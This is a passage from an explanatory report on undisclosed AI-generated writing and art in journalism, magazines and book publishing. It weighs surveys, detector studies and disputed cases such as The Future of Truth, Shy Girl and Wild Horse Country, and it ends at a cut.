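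At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged about 4.6 percent of opinion pieces but 0.7 percent of other articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, who don't work under a newsroom's daily supervision.

The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use. Two banned it, at least for producing content, but the detector had flagged an article from each.

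Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram. Both book studies used the same detector, so an unknown fault in it could affect all three studies. Russell and colleagues tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, and it flagged five. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles would be false positives. The test doesn't show how well the detector separates light editing from heavier use, which matters more for disclosure. One article it classified as human-written contained an apparently AI-generated quotation, which the reporter had probably received from a source.

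The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles from each end of the scale and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones. The errors included invented quotations and wrong dates. AI may not account for the whole difference, because small papers use more AI and may also have fewer people to check facts.

### Submissions to a magazine

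Magazine editors have to deal with AI text that is never published. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, closed to submissions on February 20, 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. By noon that day, it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones since the start of the month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). Gizmodo reported that 38 percent of submissions in the first half of the month had led to bans.

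The magazine paid 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story could earn $600. In *A Concerning Trend*, Willison quotes the magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, as saying that magazines with higher pay and no closing date had attracted more of these submissions. Clarke thought websites promoting ways to make money from writing were sending people to these magazines.

Clarkesworld reopened submissions in March 2023 with software that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which Clarke reads personally. Clarke bans an author only when certain that a story is generated or plagiarized. Some stories have been wrongly flagged, and the magazine has published a few of them. In a 2025 blog post, Clarke wrote that the system had withstood surges much worse than the one that led the magazine to close submissions.

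*2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans. That is about 130 a month more than in 2024. Suspicious stories rose by about the same number, so they account for roughly the whole increase. These figures rest on one editor's judgment, and Clarke isn't certain that every suspicious story involved AI.

Most stories in the first waves of AI submissions were generated entirely by AI and came from outside the United States. Clarke now sees more stories that are only partly generated, and the United States is the largest source. None of the suspicious stories came close to publication in 2025, but the magazine still had to sort them. Clarkesworld has put its experiments with short submission periods for stories in languages other than English on hold because of the time spent on AI submissions.

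## Surveys, interviews and reader reviews

None of the 14,419 books in the genre fiction study disclosed AI text, but sales records don't show why. Researchers and reporters have therefore asked creators, publishers and readers what they do and what they assume about one another. Their answers point to four barriers to communication. People mean different things by "using AI". Those who know about AI use often don't tell the people they pass the work to. Publishers limit authors' use of AI more strictly than their own. People accused of using AI have no reliable way to answer the accusation.

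### What novelists report

Clementine Collett, a researcher at Cambridge, surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK between February and May 2025, along with 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing. Nine in ten of the novelists had traditional publishers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, a third of the novelists used AI in their writing process, mainly to look things up. About 8 percent used it to edit text they had written without AI.

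The novelists' opinions of AI depended heavily on the task. Ninety-seven percent felt "extremely negative" about AI writing a whole novel, but only 43 percent felt that way about using it for editing and 30 percent about using it to find facts. When a novelist admits to using AI, readers may imagine a chatbot writing chapters, but the novelist probably means something like a search.

Many respondents wanted publishers to tell readers about AI use. Kevin Duffy, founder of the small publisher Bluemoose Books, plans to put an "AI free" stamp on its covers. Some novelists feared that even a suspicion of AI use could damage their reputation.

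Of the novelists surveyed, 39 percent said that AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to reduce their future earnings. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) gives several reasons, including competition from AI-generated books and online imitations published under real authors' names. Many novelists also depend on copywriting or translation, and that work is becoming scarce. They often have to guess why their income has fallen, because companies that stop commissioning copy don't usually explain why.

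Nobody has to answer a survey like this, and people who have lost money have more reason to. If novelists who had lost income were *r* times as likely to respond as the others, the true share who lost income is

true share = 0.39 / (0.39 + *r* × 0.61)

With *r* = 2, that is 24 percent. The real value of *r* is unknown, but even 24 percent would be a lot of novelists. The survey's most quoted result is that 51 percent think AI is likely to replace their work entirely. This measures how worried novelists are, but it is poor evidence of what will happen.

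### Pictures sent as instructions

*Decomposing the Associative Chain* (2026) reports interviews with 17 artists experienced in commissioned work. They described working out what a client wants as a major obstacle, because the client may not know. Some keep a library of examples so that they and the client can refer to the same example.

A generated picture could do the same job for a client who can't draw. Writers interviewed for *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) expected that turning their text into reference images would make it easier to work with designers. In *Dear Jacky*, the illustration agency Jacky Winter says an AI image gives quicker and clearer direction than a sketch and helps sell an idea to somebody who struggles to picture it. But the agency objects to the lack of consent, because some clients had fed an artist's work into an AI tool before the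 artist had agreed to the job.

The website This Week in Videogames interviewed a dozen concept artists, who design the look of characters and places for games. According to Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier*, all of them said that AI images had made their work harder, even when clients used the images only for reference. Spilled's *Concept artists say AI-generated reference images are adding work* adds that the images led to more rounds of revision and settled the look of a project too early.

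The trouble seems to come from how complete the pictures are. Suppose a client wants a tired, lonely knight and sends the artist a generated image that has the right mood but also gives the knight three belts, a fur collar and a castle in the background. A rough sketch would have left out whatever the client hadn't decided. With the generated image, the artist has to ask about each detail or guess, and the client may already have grown attached to some that weren't planned. Designers interviewed for *AIdeation* (2025) complained that AI images contained elements nobody had asked for, and one found them useful only as a "mood reference" because the details were so messy. *MAIA* (2026) argues that showing clients polished images too early may overwrite what they originally had in mind, and proposes that the client confirm every element the AI added before it goes into the instructions.

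AI images probably help convey mood and general direction, but cause confusion when nobody says which details matter. The evidence for this is a few dozen interviews. Nobody seems to have compared the number of revisions on similar jobs with and without an AI image, though that would be a fairly easy experiment.

Larger surveys of artists show that the results depend heavily on who is asked. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals, of whom 99 percent disliked generative AI and 85 percent never used it in their work. Adobe (2026), which sells AI tools, reported that 84.8 percent of US creative professionals felt positive about AI. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, recruited through a convention, trusted artists and social media, and the researchers acknowledge that a survey about AI's effects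 on the workplace may attract people with strong complaints. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* lists harms, including reduced fees and style imitation, in its survey invitation, which may discourage illustrators with different experiences from taking part. None of these samples can establish what share of all artists dislike AI.

### What counts as using AI

In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied freelancers and clients on online work platforms, in the arts and many other occupations. They interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, then asked 145 clients similar questions. Many clients allowed AI for "minor" tasks but not "major" ones, but freelancers and clients differed on which tasks were which.

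| Task given to AI | Freelancers | Clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking spelling and grammar | Minor | Minor |
| Drafting emails | Minor | Major if the email goes to customers or employers |
| Analyzing data | Usually minor, unless the data are sensitive | Major if analysis is the person's main job |
| Coming up with ideas | Often minor, especially early on | Major |

The last row matters most for books and art. An illustrator who asks a chatbot for ten cover ideas, picks one and paints it by hand may honestly report no significant AI use. The art director may think the idea was the main thing to pay for.

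Hwang and colleagues showed clients' AI policies to 100 more freelancers and asked what the policies allowed. The freelancers tended to read strict policies as looser than the clients intended, and permissive ones as stricter. The clients were partly to blame, because some policies headed "no AI" allowed it for drafting or administration. Freelancers who had already worked under explicit policies interpreted new ones more accurately.

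In Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026), Friedman says publishers and agents are struggling behind the scenes over what percentage of AI help makes a book a financial risk. But a percentage may be the wrong measure. The share of AI text would be zero in a novel whose author typed every sentence but took the plot, characters and chapter outline from a chatbot, and 100 percent in a novel written in Portuguese and translated into English by AI, even though every idea in it was the novelist's own.

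### Disclosure that stops partway

Of the 41 freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 admitted AI use only if the client asked, which was the most common policy, and five disclosed it routinely. In the surveys, 26 percent of clients expected freelancers to raise the subject themselves, but only 9 percent of freelancers said they would.

Most of these freelancers didn't think they were hiding their use of AI. Nearly two-thirds of freelancers thought clients could usually recognize AI work by looking at it. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5 on average. A freelancer may therefore take a client's silence as permission, while the client assumes from the freelancer's silence that no AI was used. Some freelancers may also be staying silent unnecessarily, since 78 percent of clients said they allowed AI while 66 percent of freelancers believed they were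 allowed to use it, though that difference could be due to chance.

Bans on AI made freelancers less likely to disclose that they had used it. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers who broke the rule to say so, but freelancers often reasoned that this would only confirm their misconduct. Their reluctance is to be expected given the penalty for disclosure in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

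A book cover passes through more hands than a typical freelance job. An illustrator might tell a designer about AI use, the designer the publisher, the publisher the shop, and the shop the reader. If each of them passes the information on 70 percent of the time, the reader gets it

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

or about a quarter of the time, although each person is fairly conscientious. The 70 percent is invented, and the figures from Hwang and colleagues suggest that it is generous. Contracts don't guarantee a better result, since the publisher Tor withdrew a cover containing AI-generated art although its contracts with both the author and the artist had banned AI, as Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI despite no-AI clauses* (2026) reports.

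### What publishers do themselves

Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026) summarizes interviews that WIRED published in October 2026 with more than two dozen publishing workers, who spoke anonymously to protect their jobs. They said that the three publishers were using AI without telling the public or getting authors' consent. Executives often directed these uses, which included emails to literary agents, publicity and back-cover copy, marketing materials and cover art.

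Agents told WIRED that they had begun to suspect some editors were writing rejection letters with AI, and employees at all three companies said they believed the agents were right. Staff at Simon & Schuster described a workshop where OpenAI representatives recommended using ChatGPT to email agents, and a 2024 contest with a $10,000 prize for the best use of AI. At HarperCollins, according to one source, the legal department told editors not to paste whole manuscripts into AI tools that were open to outsiders.

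The companies that replied didn't dispute much. Hachette said that it supports AI for "operational purposes" but not for creative work or for communicating with authors and partners. An editor there who wrote rejections with AI would have been breaking that policy, so Hachette and its staff could both be telling the truth. Simon & Schuster said that employees have a limited number of approved AI tools and don't have to use them. HarperCollins didn't respond.

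A second WIRED article that month gave the authors' side. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, one bestselling author said that the publisher's marketing copy contained invented quotations from the author's novel, and that the publisher "gaslit" them when they complained. This reverses the Milgram error, since here the publisher attributed invented words to the author. Macmillan told WIRED that its leadership had issued no directives to use Google's Gemini for any part of the publishing process, including judging agents' submission letters, though this doesn't rule out employees using it on their own initiative.

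Publishers that restrict AI in manuscripts but use it in their own offices can fairly answer a charge of hypocrisy over back-cover copy, because they need copyright in the novel but lose little if somebody copies the blurb. That answer is weaker for cover art, which a publisher would also want to protect, and it doesn't address disclosure. Authors have to say how they made the text, but an agent who gets a rejection letter can't tell whether anyone read the submission. Some agents now add contract clauses that forbid publishers to put a manuscript through a language model.

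One honest and well-informed witness is enough to establish that something happens, so anonymous interviews can do that, but they can't establish how often it happens. Two dozen people, some of them angry about layoffs, aren't a representative sample of the staff at three large companies, and outsiders can't check who they are. Some of the claims also have better support than others. The chief executive of Simon & Schuster confirmed in a memo that, as staff had said, the company had been exploring workflow-analysis software from a firm called Skan AI, though it hadn't decided to use it. The claim about rejection letters rests on what agents suspected and employees believed.

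### Whether writers worry too much

In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, Jane Friedman (2026) says she thinks much of the panic online bears little resemblance to what agencies and publishers do. She says every major publisher already uses AI in its normal business, and that writers can't really prevent somebody from pasting their work into a chatbot. Her article appeared a month before WIRED's first report, and the two agree on more of the facts than the headlines suggest.

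People disagree about how much harm AI use in publishing does. Friedman argues that some publishers and agents use closed systems, which don't train AI models on the manuscripts, and that most people in the business want to save time on routine work so they can spend more time with authors. Writers can read a company's AI policy or ask for one, and can generally trust the answer. Friedman worries more about freelance publicists, marketers and editors, who may be tempted to sell AI output as their own work. A writer who pays for an editor's opinion might find out only in a long conversation, by noticing that the editor hasn't read the book.

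The reassurance is persuasive about the worst fears. In June 2025, a group of authors warned in an open letter that publishers might release their own AI-generated books or replace editorial staff with AI, Michigan Public reported. The accounts of WIRED's interviews don't show any large American house publishing AI-written novels. The reassurance about trust is harder to accept because staff described uses of AI that their companies hadn't announced, and Friedman's evidence, like WIRED's, consists of conversations with people in the business. Friedman also guesses that many publishers run AI detectors without saying so, though Penguin Random House has acknowledged using them.

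Some fears look less exaggerated outside the United States. *AI写的书潜入线下书店* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *New Weekly*, describes an investment blogger whom an editor invited to write a book. When the blogger declined for lack of expertise, the editor suggested having AI write it.

### A manuscript with nothing wrong with it

Zhang also interviewed an editor, called Wushan in the article, who had received a manuscript from a professor at a famous university and a team of researchers. Wushan read almost half of it without noticing a wrong character or a clumsy sentence, and found this neatness so unusual that it was "a bit frightening". The manuscript also had no memorable ideas. Wushan was used to dull manuscripts, but they normally had mistakes.

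The editor ran the text through a plagiarism checker, which estimated that 60 percent of it was AI-generated and that less than 0.5 percent matched existing sources. That is very little overlap for a social science text of more than 200,000 characters, because authors in the field constantly quote one another. Wushan made up an excuse and turned the book down.

The story fits the argument that editors can no longer infer much about a writer's care from clean prose. Wushan used to spot a weak manuscript at a glance from its errors, but now has to read far enough to notice that it lacks substance. The evidence that this team used AI is weaker. Wushan knows that detectors make mistakes, and the article mentions one that classified a famous Tang dynasty essay as AI-generated. A careful team with a good copy editor and no original ideas could have produced the same manuscript. The editor gave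 a false reason for the rejection, so the professor had no chance to explain, and the team, if it had used AI, did not learn what the publisher objected to.

Another editor, who worked for an online fiction platform, usually ignored signs of AI because the business depends on speed. But one story ended with the author's instructions to the chatbot, including a request to cut down on words like "extremely" and "crazy", and the editor found this disrespectful. The author had also given the chatbot somebody else's story to blend in, which seems more serious.

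### What reviewers mean by "AI-generated"

Readers usually have only the book itself from which to judge whether AI wrote it. For *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 critical Amazon reviews (one to three stars) of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia counted the reviews that scored 5 or more. A person who scored 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 49.

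By that measure, 38 reviews (4.4 percent) expressed suspicion of AI use. The rate was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI and under 6 percent in every other category. The 35.1 percent is only 13 of 37 reviews, and nine of those 13 were about one book on making money with ChatGPT. Without that book, the rate is 4 in 19, or 21 percent. Readers of books about AI may suspect it more readily because the subject is on their minds, or these books may contain more AI text. Dibia's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

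On closer reading, two of the 38 reviews didn't mention AI authorship. The table groups the other 36 by their main evidence.

| Main evidence | Reviews |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7 |
| Style, shallow content or poor writing | 19 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A change from the author's usual style | 1 |
| Visible AI output, or an author who seems not to exist | 7 |

Only the seven reviews in the last row rely on something other than the quality or accuracy of the text. One reviewer complained that a gardening book had photographs of the wrong plants and an author who didn't exist, both of which a prospective buyer could look into.

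In many of the other reviews, "AI-generated" seems to be an insult, much as "churned out" might have been in the past. Two of them were about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. All six suspicious reviews in the computer security category were about guides to a professional exam, which have to follow the exam's list of topics and so tend to read like templates.

Dibia suggests giving more weight to a suspicion when several reviewers of the same book share it and offer concrete evidence. Eight books had two or more reviewers who voiced suspicion, and for four of those books, reviewers gave such evidence. The rule is sensible, but reviewers on a public page can read one another's reviews, so some may be repeating an accusation they found convincing rather than reaching it independently.

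Dibia chose critical reviews that other customers had marked as helpful, and about half had one star, so the 4.4 percent doesn't measure the share of readers who suspect AI. The suspected books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, but those lists would exclude any book whose sales had suffered badly from suspicion.

YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about AI in books, in a survey designed with Desireé Duffy, who runs several book businesses. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises*, 56 percent wanted to know before starting a book whether AI had played a part in it. The margin of sampling error for 1,000 people is about 3 points either way.

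A sample that represents adults doesn't necessarily represent book buyers. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), a survey of 1,147 US citizens, only 39 percent read a printed or electronic book at least weekly, and 42 percent did so rarely or never. The question about wanting to know also didn't define AI use, so the 56 percent who want to know presumably include some who care about a spelling checker and others who care only about whole AI-written chapters. They may also still buy the book.

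### Accusations nobody can answer

Chinese artists who draw anime-style characters on commission have developed a procedure for settling accusations of using AI. In an AI *duidu*, roughly a "bet", the accused artist draws a new picture on a livestream, on a subject the accuser usually chooses. Experienced artists and buyers watch, then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. Both sides often deposit money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of a commission, and the winner takes it. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part.

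The livestream shows whether the artist can draw, but not whether they drew the disputed picture. A skilled artist might have used AI to save a weekend of work, and an honest artist who spent three weeks on the original might do badly in two hours with 500 strangers commenting. Community members also disagree about what counts as AI use, for example tracing a generated image or using one for a pose. The rules sometimes changed during the livestream or after the result. One artist finished the drawing by hand and learned only after losing that this wasn't enough to win.

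Almost anything the accused did could count against them. Some accusers treated a refusal to take part as a sign of guilt. When artists posted videos to prove their innocence, accusers searched the videos for new evidence, such as a missing rough draft. Accusers were under pressure too, because people might dismiss an accusation as slander if the accuser wouldn't bet on it.

A refusal is informative only if guilty artists refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose that 80 percent of guilty artists would refuse, and so would 60 percent of innocent ones, because they are shy or don't want to show strangers their room. A refusal then multiplies the odds of guilt by

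0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33

Someone who thought guilt was 50 percent likely should now think it is 57 percent likely. The percentages are invented, but one of the accusers made the same point, telling Shen and colleagues that plenty of artists are socially anxious.

The participants described 20 of these contests, though some may have described the same one. The accuser won ten, eight were cancelled, two were still going on, and no accused artist won. This may be because accusers go ahead only when they have a strong case. But only three of the 17 participants had been accused themselves, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed cases that the artist won. The sample therefore can't show how often the voters are right.

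Some artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues now record themselves at work in case anyone accuses them of using AI, but this helps only with future pictures. Jane Friedman says writers have no straightforward way to prove that they wrote something. She also says that an organization that bans AI can't refute a writer who used it and denies it. It also can't confirm an honest writer's denial, which may be worded the same way.

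## Case reports of disputed books and pictures

Several authors lost book deals in 2026 because of disputes over AI, and in most of these disputes nobody could prove who had written what. The dispute over *The Future of Truth* was easier to settle because it concerned quotations, which anyone can compare with their sources.

### Quotations in *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI affects truth came out on May 12, 2026, with a foreword by the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. Rosenbaum said in the acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Claude. Five days after publication, a reporter asked him for the source of a quotation he had credited to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, a US military research agency.

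On May 19, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper reviewed. Rosenbaum had acknowledged "a handful" the night before and said they were accidental. The publisher, BenBella Books, didn't respond to the newspaper, and its distributor, Simon & Schuster, declined to comment. In October, Rosenbaum's *I wrote The Future of Truth* (2026) put the number of quotations that failed scrutiny at 26.

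Four of the people quoted did respond, and their answers describe different errors.

| Person quoted | What was wrong | What would have exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | She says she never said it | Asking her |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two quotations credited to her book aren't in it, and she disagrees with them | Searching the book |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | The words are hers, but from a 2023 radio interview and not the book cited | Searching the book |
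| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is real, but he says he didn't say the second part verbatim | Comparing the whole quotation with its source |

The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum writes that the early AI errors were sloppy, such as broken links, false DOIs and unsourced quotations. People caught those but missed some of the errors that read cleanly.

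Editors tend to query whatever looks odd, and the Broussard quotation didn't, because she had said it. Even McIntyre found the ideas in the quotations attributed to him consistent with his work, and objected mainly to the phrase "societal value". Barrett knew that hers were wrong because, among other things, she doesn't regard emotions as reactions. An editor would have needed her expertise, or a copy of her book, to notice the errors.

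Rosenbaum also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, an AI edit could introduce errors after quotations have been checked. For example, an assistant might check every quotation in March, and in June the author might ask a chatbot to tighten a chapter. The chatbot may reword the quotations along with the rest, and nobody has a reason to check them again. This could explain McIntyre's half-real quotation, but it is a less likely explanation for the two Barrett quotations, which look more like ordinary hallucinations.

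A spot check of the final text would probably have found the problem. The book has more than 400 citations. If it also had 400 quotations, 26 of them bad, the chance of finding at least one bad one in a random check of *n* quotations would be about

1 − (1 − 26/400)ⁿ

That is 49 percent for 10 quotations and 87 percent for 30. The number of quotations is a guess, but looking up 30 is manageable for a book that took four years.

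A misquoted person has to find out about the error before they can dispute it. Barrett could point to a printed text that anyone can search. Swisher had a harder task because nobody can search everything a journalist has ever said, so it was up to Rosenbaum to produce a source. The book did not name the DARPA researcher, so readers had nobody to ask.

Swisher got a correction, and Rosenbaum says he confirmed the wording for the new edition with her by text message, but the copies already sold are unchanged. Suing would be difficult in the United States. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a 1991 case about altered quotations, the Supreme Court considered whether the changes had materially altered the speaker's meaning. A public figure must also show that the publisher knew the words were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Part of Swisher's complaint was that the invented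 words made her sound stuffy, which is probably not defamatory.

Rosenbaum accepts full responsibility for the errors, and organizers canceled some of his events. He had disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgments, but not which sentences an editor or reader should check. His October account also quotes ChatGPT, which he had asked to clarify OpenAI's position on truth. He labels the quotation correctly, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of a company's position.

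### *Shy Girl*

The dispute over Mia Ballard's horror novel was about who had written the sentences, and here there was no source to look up. The main events, from AI Productivity and the trade press, were:

- **February 2025:** Ballard published the novel herself. It attracted thousands of ratings on the reader site Goodreads, with an average of 3.51 stars out of 5.
- **Fall 2025:** Hachette's UK company released it, and Hachette planned a US edition for April 2026.
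- **January 2026:** A YouTube video almost three hours long argued that the book showed signs of AI writing. More than a million people viewed it.
- **March 2026:** The New York Times brought Hachette what it described as evidence of AI use. On March 19, Hachette canceled the US edition. It also discontinued the British one.

The "million people" could be fewer, since one person can watch a video twice, but Hachette had clearly had time to hear the complaints. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that readers had been raising alarms about the prose for months. According to *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026), the newspaper said the title vanished from bookselling sites after the newspaper approached Hachette, while Hachette said it had decided to cancel before the article appeared. Both statements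 can be true, because the newspaper also approached Hachette before the article appeared. Neither shows whether Hachette would have canceled the book without that approach.

Ballard denies using AI to write the novel. University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) reports that she says an acquaintance she had hired to work on the self-published version used AI tools. If she is right, the book could contain AI text even though she never used a chatbot. The files she sent to the acquaintance and got back would be good evidence, because comparing them would show which sentences had changed.

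Her explanation would clear her of lying about her own work, but it wouldn't solve the publisher's copyright problem with any AI-written passages.

Some reports claimed more than the evidence supported. The headline of FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing* states as fact that AI wrote the book, although the article calls the novel "allegedly" AI-written. Readers had complained of stilted phrasing and repetitive motifs, which are also common in novels written by people. As with the Amazon reviews that Dibia collected, readers can describe the style accurately and still be wrong about its cause.

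Publishers normally edit the unpublished manuscripts they buy, but *Shy Girl* was already a finished book with an audience. Hollywood Entertainment News' *Everyone is Freaking Out About AI in Books* quotes the editor Emily Hughes, who says that such books almost always get minimal editing before the new edition. Hughes had read *Shy Girl* the year before and hadn't suspected AI. The New Publishing Standard asks whether the publisher relied on sales figures instead of reading the book. The question is fair, but even careful reading might not have helped, given how badly people do in blind tests.

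Hachette lost one book from a large list, but Ballard told the newspaper that the affair had changed her life and that her mental health was at an all-time low.

### Jerry Falade's crime novel

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Texas, had never published a book-length work of fiction when 14 publishers bid for the US rights to his novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* in July 2026. Minotaur, which belongs to Macmillan, won with an offer for two books. The reported amount ranged from $2 million to $4 million and was most often a little over $2 million. The deal had collapsed by the end of the month.

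Accounts differ on who ended the book deal. The AI incident database of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has two AI-generated summaries of the case. *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026) says Minotaur canceled the contract after detectors raised suspicions, and gives the author's name as "Valade". *Author Loses $2M Book Deal After AI Use Allegations Spark Controversy* (2026) says the agent and the publishers both withdrew.

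Better sources agree that the agents acted first. A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima quotes the letter from Falade's agency, Europa Content, telling publishers that it could no longer support the book. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) also reports that the deal collapsed after the agents contacted the publisher.

Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) gives the agents' version. They asked Falade about AI before the auction, and he assured them he hadn't used it in writing or editing. After the sale, an editor acquiring the book raised questions. When the agents went back to Falade, parts of his account changed. They decided they could no longer confirm how the manuscript had developed, but they didn't say AI had written it.

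Falade denies that it did. He says he used AI only for research and that nobody asked him about it. That last claim contradicts the agents' account. It is also the easiest part of the dispute to check, since an email or a note of a phone call could settle it without deciding who wrote the novel.

Falade may have been honest in both of his conflicting accounts, though this is only a guess. According to *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), an unsigned essay from SmarterArticles, he ran an AI model on his own computer and asked it about topics such as the chemistry of getting rid of a body. A novelist might not count that as using AI "in the writing process", while an agent might. Hwang and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between freelancers and clients.

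SmarterArticles also reports that the agency never ran a detector, because it had found his explanation credible. Other people ran one without his consent. One report counted 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the "not X, but Y" type. Such a count is meaningless without the length of the text. Forty-six em dashes is about one every 1,700 words in an 80,000-word novel, which is hardly excessive, but one every 65 words in a 3,000-word sample.

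Falade, who is Black, believes race played a part. He says that when a Black writer's work attracts a lot of attention, people assume it can't be the writer's own. One case can't confirm or rule this out. It would help to know what the editor asked and whether the editor asks white authors similar questions.

Plagiarism Today considers it significant that the agents pulled the book, since they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. Their decision is good evidence that they had serious doubts, but weaker evidence about the novel itself, because the agency also has to sell its other clients' books to these publishers. A reputation for selling books it can't vouch for might cost it more than one commission.

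Falade says he has dated drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages that document the book's development. He has hired a lawyer and still intends to publish it.

### Eleven drafts and a notebook

Plagiarism Today advised other writers to keep every draft and note so that they could answer anyone who questioned their work. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, a first-time novelist, had kept hers when her work was questioned in November 2026.

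The literary agent Sara O'Keefe had sold or was selling *Wild Horse Country*, a debut love story set at a mustang sanctuary, in several countries. Then a British publisher ran the manuscript through the detector Pangram, which suggested that it might be AI-generated, and O'Keefe withdrew the book. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals being cancelled included a two-book offer from the German publisher Ullstein.

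O'Keefe explained the decision in a letter to colleagues, which the publicist Kathleen Schmidt reposted from a newsletter. O'Keefe had asked Mertens about AI when they first spoke, and Mertens had said categorically that she hadn't used it. Their contract also had a clause on AI. When doubts arose, Mertens produced 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but O'Keefe wrote that significant doubt remained.

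Mertens denies using AI. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that she points to her drafts, handwritten notes and research, and Entangled Text reports that she is taking legal advice. Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged a manuscript that two other detectors reportedly had not.

O'Keefe had done most of what people criticize other agents for not doing. She asked the author early, got a clear answer and put the rule in writing. None of this helped, because the detector result cast doubt on the author's answer.

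Drafts are more informative, but only if someone reads them. A flagged passage that grows from a rough note through six versions is strong evidence of a human writer. If a passage first appears complete in draft four, somebody should ask where it came from. O'Keefe wrote in her letter that she had heard of the concerns at nine o'clock that morning. If each draft ran to 90,000 words, 11 drafts would total about a million, which nobody can compare in a day. She could perhaps have traced a dozen flagged passages in that time, or told publishers that she was looking into the concerns and would report back in a fortnight.

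Another publisher, Simon & Schuster, defended its author against similar evidence. In July 2026, The Atlantic wrote that *Daggermouth*, a self-published romance that Simon & Schuster had acquired, had hallmarks of AI use, citing research by Chakrabarty that had also relied on Pangram. The author, H. M. Wolfe, denies the claim. Simon & Schuster told the Wall Street Journal that Wolfe wrote the book and that nobody should draw conclusions from detectors that produce false positives.

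Chakrabarty suspects that sales explain the company's loyalty, because *Daggermouth* was already a bestseller. Dropping a book that is already selling does cost a publisher more than dropping an unpublished one, which might not have sold. But Simon & Schuster could also have seen Wolfe's drafts or worked with her closely enough to be sure.

### A prize-winning short story

Publishers at least deal with authors over months. The judges of a writing competition may know nothing about the entrants beyond the stories themselves.

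The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words. According to The Free Press (2026), a team of readers and then a five-judge panel cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* (2026) reports a regional prize of £2,500. The literary magazine *Granta* published the winning stories.

The organizers announced the winners on May 13, 2026. On May 18, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, posted on Bluesky that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove", looked entirely AI-generated. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes how quickly this theory spread and the debate over whether the winning author had written the story at all. The award, publication and accusation are established facts, but the claim that AI wrote the story is an allegation.

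Repeated rounds of judging could magnify a small problem. Suppose that 5 percent of entries are AI-generated and that such an entry is twice as likely as a human one to survive each of three cuts. The odds that a winner is AI-generated are then

(0.05 / 0.95) × 2³ ≈ 0.42

or about 30 percent. If an AI entry is only half as likely to survive each cut, the figure falls below 1 percent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for this prize, but blind tests have found that readers sometimes prefer AI writing, so organizers can't assume that good judges will weed it out.

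The organizers could have interviewed five people about their drafts before announcing anything, though hardly all 7,806. A private conversation would have been kinder to an innocent winner than a public argument five days after the award.

### Pictures

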